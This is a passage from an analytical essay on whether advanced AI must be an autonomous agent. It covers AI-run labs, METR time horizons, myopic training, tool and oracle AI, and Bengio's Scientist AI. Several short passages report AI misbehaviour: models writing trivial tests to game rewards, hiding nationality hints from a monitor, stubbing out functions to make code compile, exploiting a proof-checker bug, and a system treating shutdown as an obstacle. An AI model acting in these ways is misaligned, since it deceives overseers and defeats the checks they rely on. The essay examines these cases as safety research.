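Another tenfold improvement adds another 6.6 days. The same arithmetic would apply to an ASI, however intelligent, and it would need new instruments to gain each extra week. For many problems, nobody yet knows the right equations, so a simulation can only show what follows from its designers' guesses.

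Different problems therefore need very different amounts of new contact with the world:

| Problem | What can settle it | New physical contact |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | A proof checker | None |
| Predicting the shape of an ordinary protein | A model trained on earlier measurements | Little, mostly spot checks |
| Finding a cheaper recipe for a chemical | Many quick experiments | A lot, but it can run in parallel |
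| Showing that a drug is safe for five years | Patients who take it for years | A lot, and slow |

The premise is true of the last two rows. For the case for agency, it then matters who provides the contact.

### What AI-run laboratories have done

A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, became the best-known attempt to let AI run physical experiments. Its robots mix powders, heat them in furnaces and examine the products with X-rays, while software chooses recipes and revises those that fail. In a 2023 paper, its developers reported that it had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 it attempted. According to the paper, 35 of the 41 came from recipes that software had derived from the published literature, and only six from recipes revised after failed attempts.

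Other chemists, including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop, disputed the result in 2024. They argued that the automated X-ray analysis was unreliable and that A-Lab hadn't discovered any new materials. In their view, many of the products were known compounds in which different atoms share the same positions at random, and the software had mistaken them for new, ordered ones. In January 2026 A-Lab's developers published a correction that revised their claims about what the laboratory had made and whether it was new. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* now treats A-Lab as evidence that such a system can work as a whole, not as evidence of how many materials it discovered. The dispute also shows that physical experiments correct mistakes only if someone interprets the measurements properly.

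In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a more convincing gain. They connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's automated laboratory and asked it to lower the cost of making a protein with cell machinery in a test tube instead of living cells. GPT-5 designed a batch of reactions, received the results and designed the next batch. Over six rounds, the laboratory ran more than 36,000 different reactions, and the protein's cost fell to 40% below the best earlier result. People improved the protocols, handled the chemicals and supervised the work. The experiment covered only one protein, which is fluorescent and easy to measure, so it shows only that AI can optimise a recipe when every test returns a clear number.

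Language models do less well when they operate delicate equipment themselves. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* describes a 2025 study of AILA, an AI assistant for atomic-force microscopes, which trace a surface with a very fine tip. Models that answered questions about the subject well did not reliably do well in the laboratory, and they sometimes departed from their instructions, which the researchers called "sleepwalking". In August 2026 Anthropic previewed a common software interface through which AI agents can run microscopes, liquid-handling robots and other equipment. When some things failed, the laboratories that tried it still needed experts who understood the equipment.

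Even when a problem requires an experiment, an ASI doesn't necessarily have to run it autonomously in its own laboratory. For example, Robin, an AI system that the research organisation FutureHouse presented in 2025, proposed ripasudil, an existing eye drug, as a possible treatment for a common cause of blindness. Robin also suggested the experiments and analysed the data, while human scientists did the laboratory work.

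The Ginkgo project could have worked in much the same way. One person couldn't feasibly pipette 36,000 reactions by hand, but a robot can carry out a list of instructions without choosing them. The AI made its main decisions between rounds. If a scientist had spent a day reviewing each of the six designs, the project would have taken six days longer. A week of human review would lengthen a three-year drug trial by an even smaller proportion.

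Human approval becomes impractical when an experiment needs decisions faster than people can make them. In 2022 Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center used a neural network to control the superheated gas in an experimental fusion reactor. It adjusted the voltages of the reactor's magnetic coils 10,000 times a second, too fast for an operator to follow an AI's written suggestions. But the controller was a small network trained in a simulator for that task alone. An oracle could design a similar controller and leave people to decide whether to switch it on.

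## Testing whether long projects need one persistent agent

The fourth premise is that an AI can carry out a project as long as a ten-year drug programme only if a single agent stays with it and keeps pursuing the same goal. Different people often start and finish such a programme, but somebody has to keep track of what it is for and what comes next. The argument for the premise starts from the fact that long tasks are harder than short ones, even when every step is easy.

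### How errors add up

Suppose a task has $n$ steps, all of which must succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability $p$. The chance of completing the task is $p^n$. A 20-step task with 97% reliability per step succeeds 54% of the time, and a 1,000-step task with 99.9% reliability per step succeeds 37% of the time. To have an even chance of completing a million steps, a system could fail on only about one step in 1.4 million.

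This calculation assumes that nobody ever corrects a mistake. Suppose a check catches nine mistakes in ten and the system repairs them. A 97% success rate per step then becomes 99.7%, and twenty steps succeed 94% of the time. A 99.9% rate becomes 99.99%, and 1,000 steps succeed 90% of the time. So how long a task a system can manage depends on both how rarely it makes mistakes and how reliably it catches them. Either a persistent agent or an outside check can catch them.

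### What a time horizon measures

The best-known measurements of length come from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the successful people's times, although METR relies on estimates for some tasks. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its success rate:

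$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs, $S(t)$ is the agent's predicted chance of success, and $\beta$ sets how steeply that chance falls. Since $S(h)$ is one half, $h$ is the 50% time horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original 2025 study, $h$ was 59 minutes and the 80% horizon was 15 minutes. Those two horizons correspond to a $\beta$ of about 1, which gives the model a 20% chance at a four-hour task.

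The 2025 study found that the horizon doubled about every seven months. It has since grown faster. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts the doubling time since 2023 at about 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158. It gives Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added in February 2026, a horizon of about 12 hours. METR had reported 14.5 hours before it corrected a statistical mistake. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and most results stayed within the earlier margins of error.

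But METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the larger set as nearly saturated. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. By October it still had no time horizon for several later models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. So 12 hours is not a good estimate of what the best models could do in late 2026.

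The numbers are also easy to misread. A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 12 hours, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. METR compares agents with people new to the project, not employees who know it well. The tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which some agents exploit. According to Metavert, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate.

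*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* therefore treats a longer time horizon as evidence that an agent is more capable, but not that it can work autonomously for long periods. The time a task takes humans measures its difficulty, not how long someone can safely leave an agent unattended. Many jobs also require reliability far above 50%.

### Do agents get steadier as they work?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for METR's results. Perhaps an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of work, measured in human time, just as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. Its success rate would then be

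$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

and the 50% horizon $h$ would be its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This is what one would expect if a long task were a chain of small ones and the agent rarely recovered from a mistake.

The model fitted roughly as well as METR's curve, with one parameter fewer. It predicts an 80% horizon 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon, and METR measured a ratio of 0.25 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It fitted human results less well. People succeeded at about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so a constant failure rate would give them a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time.

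In February 2026 Ord changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that let the failure rate vary:

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^{k}}$$

The failure rate is constant if $k$ is 1 and falls as the task goes on if $k$ is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of $k$ were below 1 for every model, typically around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. For an agent with a 12-hour horizon, a $k$ of 0.6 instead of 1 raises the chance of completing a 24-hour task from 25% to 35%, but it shortens the longest task the agent can do with 99% reliability from about ten minutes to under 40 seconds. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon about twenty times as long as his. Ord calls these high-reliability horizons deeply uncertain.

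If an agent's failure rate fell as it got to know a task, that would be an argument for persistent agents. *On Economics of A(S)I Agents* points out that replacing the agent halfway would lose that reliability, because each fresh agent would restart at the high initial failure rate.

However, Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves like METR's can't show whether the failure rate falls during a task. Suppose an agent fails at 10% an hour on half of all tasks and at 50% an hour on the other half. Its average success rate is 70% on one-hour tasks and 31% on five-hour tasks. With a constant 70% success rate per hour, it would complete 17% of five-hour tasks. The agent therefore seems to become steadier, but its failure rate never changes on any task. The average changes because easy tasks make up more of the successes as tasks get longer. METR's data contain this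 kind of mixture. Among tasks around GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Zhao also ran four experiments with two open models on an artificial task in which a program could check every step. When he asked for twice as many steps, the models did worse on the same first steps every time. Having to read longer lists seemed to account for the largest part of the effect. These results favour shorter assignments, but the exercises were short, so they don't rule out that an agent gains useful understanding over weeks on a real project.

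### Soares's argument that long tasks require goals

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has a more general argument for persistence. Consider again the program that has three years to make a taxi company profitable. Fuel prices jump, the city caps fares, and the firm that services the cars goes bankrupt. Soares's reasoning runs as follows:

1. A long task in the real world meets obstacles that nobody predicted, so the original plan won't be enough.
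2. A system that gives up at each obstacle, or drifts off towards something else, will rarely reach its target.
3. A system that does reach it reliably must therefore notice obstacles, find ways around them and turn back towards the same target.
4. Steering towards one outcome from many starting points, whatever gets in the way, is what Soares means by "wanting" it. He is describing behaviour and makes no claim about feelings.

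So an AI can't become good at long tasks without also behaving more as if it wanted things. Soares adds, though he says he argues less for this point, that the system may want something other than what its developers trained it for. Similarly, evolution selected people for having descendants, but people invented contraception. A system that is good at removing obstacles might then treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

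The first three steps are persuasive, but they show only that something has to keep directing the project. Real taxi companies outlive their managers because each new manager inherits the accounts, the contracts and the owners' instructions. A human board could keep the three-year target and start a new AI session every Monday to ask how to deal with the latest problem. No session would need a goal beyond giving a good answer. Eric Drexler's proposal to build advanced AI as a collection of bounded services relies on much the same idea.

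Soares could reply that the board is then doing the steering, and that the company will cope only with obstacles the board understands in time. If the board also hands the replanning to the sessions, they steer towards profit together, and the combined system wants profit in his sense, however short each session is. But the target would then be in a written instruction that people can read and change, so it doesn't automatically follow that the system would resist shutdown.

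### A million moves by systems that each make one

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested how finely one can divide a long task. It used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves. Reasoning models that tried to write out the whole solution had failed at around eight disks.

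The researchers made separate calls to a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, for each move. Each call received the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returned one move and the new position. A program kept collecting answers for each step until one answer led every other by three votes. It threw out answers that were badly formatted or too long, because these often reflected faulty reasoning.

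If the right answer has a single wrong rival and the errors are independent, the chance of getting all $s$ steps right is

$$P = \left(1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}\right)^{-s}$$

where $p$ is the chance that one answer is right and $k$ is the lead required. With $k = 1$ the formula reduces to $p^s$, the sum without error correction. For a million steps at 99% reliability, that is practically zero. A lead of three raises it to about 34%, and a lead of four to about 99%. GPT-4.1 mini made roughly one error in 1,000, so a lead of three was enough, and the system solved the puzzle without a single mistake.

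That took at least three million calls. If each call handles one step, the number of calls grows only slightly faster than the number of steps. Giving each call many steps quickly becomes impractical at the same error rate. At 99% reliability per move, only about one answer in 23,000 would get 1,000 moves in a row right, so there would be almost no correct answers to vote for.

Voting also fails if a model gives the same wrong answer more often than the right one. One move in the experiment took 18 rounds of voting, for no obvious reason, before the right answer won.

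The puzzle was unusually easy to divide into separate calls. The position fits into three short lists, so each call needed only a few lines of information. Every step had one right answer, nothing unexpected could happen, and the researchers supplied the strategy. Cognizant's own summary, *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), describes the achievement as executing a known plan. In METR's typical long task, by contrast, someone debugs a complex system, and each repair reveals a problem that makes sense only in light of what they have already tried.

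Meyerson and colleagues also began testing, on a small scale, whether models can divide a task themselves. Their system split multiplications into simpler parts and voted on both the splits and the answers. It solved every five-digit problem and about 95% of the six-digit ones. That is still far from planning a drug programme, but the main experiment refutes the claim that a million dependent steps require a system with a lasting goal. In that experiment, the only thing that persisted between model calls was an ordinary program that passed along the position of the disks.

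### Training a system to look one step ahead

A system that works in short sessions could still learn to care about distant results if its training rewarded them. Ordinary RL does this. At each step $i$, it trains a system to maximise

$$r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for that step and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose to maximise only

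$$r_i + a_i$$

where $a_i$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the step looks for the future. This is called myopic training, because the system gains nothing from what actually happens later. The foresight comes from the overseer.

In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary RL taught it to write correct but very easy tests, which a poor program could pass. With myopic training, the model scored lower on its own tests but wrote better programs, which the researchers confirmed with separate tests. In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications and then decided on them, and it received more reward if its decisions depended on nationality. It learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries under ordinary RL, but not under myopic training. A monitor didn't notice the hints.

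A myopically trained system won't learn a brilliant plan that its overseer fails to appreciate, and Farquhar and colleagues doubt that it could find AlphaGo's move 37. The same limit on human judgement led Silver and Sutton to want rewards from the world. The experiments with language models had only two steps each, so they are weak evidence about projects that last a year. They do show that a system can contribute to a plan without any reward for how the plan turns out.

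### Rewriting half a million lines of code in 11 days

The best real test so far is the rewrite of Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner (2026), describes how he did it with Claude in 11 days. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to rewrite its 535,496 lines of Zig. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, but the result is in public use. Willison found the new version inside his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

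Sumner split the rewrite of Bun among many copies of Claude instead of giving it to one agent. He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate each pattern in the old code, and Claude wrote the conclusions into a guide. He then ran about 50 automated workflows, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at a time. One copy translated a file, two others looked for mistakes, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the translator's reasoning, so that they wouldn't share its assumptions.

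The list of remaining work came from the code. At one point the compiler, which turns source code into a program a computer can run, reported about 16,000 errors, and the workflow divided them among the copies. Later, failing tests served as the list. The full set of tests made more than a million checks, and Sumner merged the new code once it passed them all. The work would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. It introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed.

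Apparently no copy of Claude had to follow the project from beginning to end. The guide, the tests and the lists of errors preserved what the next copy needed to know, and Sumner did much of the kind of steering that Soares describes. For example, when he told the copies to make the code compile, some of them replaced faulty functions with placeholders that did nothing. He changed the instructions, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

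So the port is good evidence against the need for one persistent agent, but not against the need for agents, because each copy edited files and responded to what it found. The project was also easier to divide than most, because the old code showed what every part of the new code should do. A team designing a new product has no such original to copy, and neither do agents doing AI research.

By contrast, The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* describes one model's single long attempt at a task from MirrorCode, a benchmark in which models rebuild existing programs. The run cost $2,600, and no model has solved the benchmark's largest tasks. The run can't be fairly compared with Bun because the models, budgets and tasks all differed. Even in a fair test, one continuous agent might differ less from a relay of short sessions than it sounds. A language model can take in only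 so much text at once, so an agent that runs for weeks has to work partly from notes or summaries, as a relay does.

### Long tasks, long-lived systems and long-term goals

People often treat a long task, a long-lived system and a long-term goal as one thing. They see a time horizon rise from one hour to 12 and conclude that AI systems are becoming persistent agents with plans of their own. The three can come apart:

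| Example | Is the task long? | Does one AI system last throughout? | Does the AI have a long-term goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks | Yes | No | No |
| The Bun port | Yes | Apparently not | Not needed; Sumner and the tests kept the target |
| A navigation app that runs for years | No | Yes | No |
| The program that manages a taxi company | Yes | Yes | Yes |

METR's horizon is relevant only to the first of these questions. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* distinguishes several meanings of "persistence": the text of a conversation, a memory of past events, a record from which someone can resume a task, a learned skill, and lasting permission to act. A company could give its AI a complete record of a project and still require a person to renew its permission every morning.

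A system that runs in short sessions can still have long-term goals. In ten minutes, it could act towards a goal a year away, for example by leaving instructions for the next session. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that myopic training removes one incentive for such behaviour but doesn't rule it out, since a model may have picked up longer-term aims elsewhere in its training.

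## Comparing agents with systems that only answer questions

The fifth premise is that no system that only answers questions can match one that acts. A fair test compares agents with the best answering system anyone can design, which would be far better than today's chatbots without internet access. People have been proposing such systems since at least 2012.

### Karnofsky's tool and Yudkowsky's reply

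Karnofsky set out the idea of tool AI in May 2012, in a critique of the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute expected advanced AI to pursue goals and worked on making those goals safe. Karnofsky thought people should expect a tool by default. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes his argument that programmers can separate calculating the best action from executing it in most or all modern software. For instance, IBM's Watson competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could instead have listed its top answers with a score for each.

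If he is right, the fifth premise looks weak, because all the thinking happens in the calculation, which tools and agents share.

Yudkowsky, who had co-founded the institute, replied a month later that reporting a plan in a user-friendly way is a hard problem. Google Maps can show its whole plan because a route is a short list of roads and everyone knows what drivers care about. A plan to wipe out malaria might have millions of consequences. The tool would have to pick out the few that people need to know about. To do this well, it would have to understand what people value, which is also a large part of making an agent safe.

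A tool might fail to mention a side effect of its plan, which is a good reason to doubt that tools are safe. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that they can be superintelligent, because the plan could still be brilliant. Most of the debate about tool AI has concerned safety, and its conclusions prove little about capability.

### Oracles that people can check

Bostrom's discussion of oracles, which Branwen summarises, is also mainly about safety. One advantage of an oracle is that people can easily check some of its answers. If it gives the factors of a large number, anyone can multiply them. When checking takes a lot of work, people can test a random sample. Suppose an oracle predicts how 1,000 chemicals will behave and gets 50 of them wrong. Testing 60 at random will turn up at least one error about 96% of the time. But if the oracle gets only one wrong, and it is the one that matters,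 testing 60 will find it only 6% of the time. Sampling will therefore usually catch an error-prone oracle but may well miss a deceptive one.

Bostrom also worried that an oracle might steer its users towards easy questions, or change the world to make it easier to predict. And people could misuse even a perfectly obedient oracle.

### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler proposed comprehensive AI services as an alternative to both the single agent and the single oracle. Each service performs a bounded task, such as translating a contract or designing a chip, with limited time and resources. The collection is comprehensive because some services develop new ones to fill any gaps. A city that wanted a new railway might have one service draft ten routes, another estimate their costs and a third look for flaws. Officials would choose a route, and other services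 would help build it. The collection could do everything a superintelligent railway planner could, although no part of it would have the goal of getting the railway built.

Drexler allowed for services that act, such as one that drives a bus, so his proposal challenges the idea of one agent with a long-term goal much more than the idea that AI has to act. The Bun rewrite, in which many copies of Claude each did a small part, is some evidence that dividing work this way can succeed.

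Genewein and colleagues discuss a related route to ASI. If individual AIs stopped improving near human level, developers could still run more of them, and a large enough group might become superhuman even if no member were a genius. They cite one estimate that the number of AIs developers can run grows about 25-fold a year, which would turn 1,000 into about 16 million in three years. They leave open which problems such groups could solve. Some problems might require an exceptional individual, however many competent ones work on them.

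Building a system from small, bounded components also doesn't guarantee that the whole will behave like a tool, because together they can produce behaviour that nobody intended. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 case study in which a group of AI agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Other agents pointed out the cheating, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott.

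### Theories, answers and experiments in Scientist AI

The most detailed design for an answering system comes from Yoshua Bengio and his collaborators. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues) divides agency into affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence, and proposes limiting the first two while increasing the third. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but cannot act on the world. The example shows that intelligence can survive the loss of the power to act, though such a person has usually spent years acting before losing it.

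The 2025 design has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses them to answer questions. The system gives each theory a weight according to how plausible it was in advance and how well it fits the data. It then averages the theories' predictions:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{data}) = \sum_{T} P(T \mid \text{data})\, P(\text{answer} \mid T)$$

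Here $T$ is a theory and $P(T \mid \text{data})$ is its weight. Suppose fish are dying in a river. The system gives a weight of 50% to pesticide from a farm, 30% to low oxygen and 20% to a parasite. Someone asks whether the fish will recover if the farm stops spraying. The pesticide theory makes recovery 90% likely, and the other two make it 10% likely. The answer is

$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.5$$

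The aim is for such answers to be calibrated, which means that events the system calls 50% likely happen about half the time.

The same weights can show which experiment to run next. A good experiment is one whose result should remove a lot of uncertainty about which theory is true:

$$\text{expected information} = H(T) - \mathbb{E}\big[H(T \mid \text{result})\big]$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over possible results. The uncertainty about the fish is about 1.49 bits. If each test gives a perfectly reliable yes or no about one cause, the pesticide test removes 1 bit on average, the low-oxygen test 0.88 and the parasite test 0.72. Measuring something that all three theories predict equally well removes no uncertainty. The system would recommend the pesticide test, and a person could take the sample.

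Bengio and colleagues conclude that scientific discovery doesn't need reinforcement learning agents. They expect Scientist AI to help human researchers, check the actions of AI agents, and eventually help design a safer ASI. The example supports part of this, since choosing an informative experiment requires only predictions. But the formula doesn't include cost or harm. The most informative test of the pesticide theory might be to pour the chemical into a healthy lake, so someone has to decide which experiments are acceptable.

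### Separating facts from claims

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop the design further in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Its central component is a Predictor, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, for which the Predictor returns 0.05. LawZero is the non-profit that Bengio founded in 2025 to build the system.

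The training data go through a step called contextualization, which separates what someone said from what is true. Measurements, proofs and the outputs of programs enter the data as facts. A website's claim that a herb cures colds enters only as a record that the website made the claim. The Predictor then has to infer why the website made the claim. The herb may work, or the website may sell it. This lets the system learn from advertisements without learning to imitate them.

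For a harder question, a second component called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof sketch. The Predictor estimates how likely each one is, and the system averages over several explanations.

Training follows a rule called consequence invariance, under which the Predictor is never rewarded for the effects of its answers. It learns from a fixed set of data. Developers can add later events to the data for a future training run, but they can't choose between versions of the Predictor based on what happened after release.

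Ordinary code outside the Predictor, called the scaffold, decides whether to release each answer. It asks the Predictor how likely some specified harm is if the answer goes out ($p_1$) and if it doesn't ($p_0$). The scaffold withholds the answer if

$$\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} \ge \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is a threshold that the designers choose. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin, and the Predictor puts the risk from answering at 30%. If the risk without an answer were 1%, answering would multiply the odds of harm by about 42, and the scaffold would return "no prediction".

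A similar check can apply to another AI's actions. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes a software patch, and the Predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the vulnerability, interrupt an essential service or introduce a new weakness.

### Could the Predictor have hidden goals?

A Predictor might still develop goals that nobody gave it. Bengio and colleagues prove an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous one:

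$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R$$

Among all the Predictors that training could start from, $R$ is the largest share that are dangerous at any given level of fit to the data. $C$ is the most by which training could multiply that share. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. The proof is a few lines of algebra, so the argument depends on whether $R$ and $C$ are small.

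They argue that $R$ is small because serious harm usually takes many coordinated mistakes. For example, the Predictor might check a mental-health chatbot's replies, and a disaster would require it to approve 100 dangerous replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made any given mistake and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$.

Bengio and colleagues offer this number only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. Mistakes within one model are often closely related. If a model falsely believes that agreeing with people never harms them, for example, that one belief could cause all 10,000 at once. The guarantee doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and nobody can directly compute $C$ or $R$. The argument gives a plausible reason to expect few scheming Predictors, but not a measured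 failure rate.

Even a perfect safety proof wouldn't show that the Predictor could become superintelligent. Bengio and colleagues argue that with more computing power, its probabilities should approach those that ideal reasoning from the same data would give. This claim is about the limit, so we can infer little from it about how well an affordable system would perform. The argument also assumes that the distinction between facts and claims works in fields with few direct measurements, and they acknowledge that this still needs testing.

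### What LawZero has built by late 2026

LawZero is well funded for a research non-profit. It started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that it has since received CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany. In July 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components of Scientist AI (LawZero, 2026).

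LawZero has published far less evidence about performance. The experiment on its research page tested existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, not Scientist AI. The models could tell when researchers had disturbed their internal activity, and could often identify the affected sentence with perfect accuracy. The 2026 safety paper lists what contextualization has to achieve but doesn't give a finished algorithm for it, and leaves much of the empirical testing to future work. Be Giant reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other AI systems.

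Scientist AI could be a counterexample to the fifth premise, but nobody has yet tested whether it is. A guardrail that catches bad software patches would be useful, but it would do little to settle the question. Better evidence would be a Predictor that matched an agent trained with the same computing power when both were tested on scientific questions new to them.

### Running an oracle in a loop

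Critics of systems that only answer questions point out that such a system easily becomes an agent. Bengio and colleagues themselves describe how someone could do this by asking the system which action would best achieve a goal, carrying it out, telling the system what happened and asking again.

Bengio and colleagues reply that preventing such misuse will take technical guardrails, security and laws. That is a sensible answer to the safety problem, but the objection counts against the fifth premise. If a few lines of code can turn an oracle into a superhuman agent, the oracle must already have had most of the necessary knowledge and planning ability. The loop adds feedback, which can be very valuable, as the failures of the passive Atari player showed. Still, the first ASI would have been an oracle until someone ran the loop. Even if that period lasted only an afternoon, it would be long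 enough to decide some forecasting questions.

### When the best plan is to build an agent

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, gives a subtler argument in *Tools want to become agents*. Suppose someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the available resources. One of those resources is the tool itself, which may be cleverer than anyone who would carry out the plan. For almost any goal, the best plan may therefore be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. The plan might do this implicitly, by having people copy the tool's software into an agent, or simply consult the tool often and always follow its advice.

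One commenter replied that a tool with a limited task won't do this. Google Maps doesn't send someone to Timbuktu when they ask for directions to Tunbridge Wells, and a tool whose task is to suggest a plan and then stop will stop. Armstrong answered that the tool can suggest a plan that turns it into an agent, and then stop.

Armstrong is right that an instruction to stop calculating places no limit on the plan. But his argument applies to a tool that searches for the most effective plan. People could instead ask a predictor to assess plans they wrote themselves, and they can also reject a suggestion. He acknowledged in the discussion that it was unclear how far his simple case carries over to real systems. Even if it carries over completely, it shows that agents get more done, not that the tool was any less intelligent, since the tool found the plan.

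### Forecasts that make themselves true

An oracle can influence the world without giving any advice. Genewein and colleagues warn that an oracle has an incentive to make the future more predictable even if its only goal is to reduce its future prediction errors. LawZero compares this to a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then plays badly on purpose.

Suppose a bank's customers read an oracle's forecast of the chance that the bank will fail this month. If the forecast is 10%, they stay calm and the true chance is 10%. If it is 99%, they rush to withdraw their money and the true chance becomes 99%. Both forecasts match the true chance, but the average squared error is 0.09 for the first and about 0.01 for the second. A system rewarded for measured accuracy would do better by causing the run on the bank.

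Consequence invariance directly addresses this problem. A Predictor that learns only from fixed records isn't rewarded for causing a bank run, because today's forecast can't change last year's bank failures. When two forecasts would both come true, the scaffold chooses by an explicit rule, such as preferring the one that makes harm less likely. The 2025 paper suggests another method, which is to ask what would happen if the AI didn't exist or had no influence.

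The reply works as long as developers follow the rule. But a company would bring the incentive back if it kept whichever version had the best forecasting record after release, and companies often choose products this way. In any case, an oracle that manipulated banks might still be superintelligent, so this objection is also about safety.

### The cost of restraint

A harmless predictor might be worse at science than an agent. Branwen argues that a system learns and thinks better when it can act, and trial and error took Go programs well beyond human skill. The Scientist AI proposal excludes rewards for outcomes in the world.

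Scientist AI may still be able to use trial and error inside the computer. Its Explainer could try many proof sketches, and its data can include proofs and the results of running code. Being limited to answering questions might therefore be only a small disadvantage in mathematics. It would probably be a larger one in a field such as chemistry, where an agent could learn directly from its own experiments. Scientist AI could use new results when someone included them in a question, but it could learn from them permanently only in its next training run.

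The guardrail can block legitimate requests too. A toxicologist developing an antidote may need the same information a poisoner wants, and would then also receive "no prediction".

Bengio and colleagues reply that more computing power makes their system both more accurate and safer, whereas it tends to make current systems more prone to deception. If so, a predictor might catch up with an agent given enough computing power. A less scrupulous competitor with the same chips could still reach superintelligence first by building an agent. That would be a reason to expect agents to do so first, but it wouldn't make the fifth premise true.

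### How much speed does human approval cost?

The competition claim was that people would rather have a job done than get advice on it. Branwen's examples include a passenger who just wants to arrive and an investor who wants a profit more than an excellent stock tip.

Agents can also be faster. If an AI works for an hour on each step and a person then takes an hour to approve it, removing the approval at most doubles the speed. The approval takes up a larger share of the time as the AI gets faster. If a new model does the same work in six minutes, each step takes 66 minutes with approval and six without it, so removing the approval makes the work 11 times as fast.

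This overstates the advantage when the AI can work on other things while it waits, or when physical processes limit how fast the work can go, as in a drug trial.

Speed also has to pay for extra mistakes. Suppose a company completes 100 tasks a day with human approval and 200 without it, and earns $10 from each. Mistakes occur in 0.1% of tasks with approval and 1% without it. If the average mistake costs $X$ dollars, the daily profits are equal when

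$$1{,}000 - 0.1X = 2{,}000 - 2X \quad\Longrightarrow\quad X \approx 526$$

Leaving aside the reviewer's wages, the company should keep the approval step if an average mistake costs more than about $526. So it would let an AI book restaurant tables without review, but not approve mortgages.

Whether the company keeps the reviewer also depends on who pays for mistakes. If the average mistake costs $2,000 and the company pays all of it, the company expects to make $800 a day with approval and lose $2,000 a day without it. If customers bear 90% of the cost, the company pays only $200 per mistake. It then expects to make $980 a day with approval and $1,600 without it, so it removes the reviewer even though society as a whole loses money.

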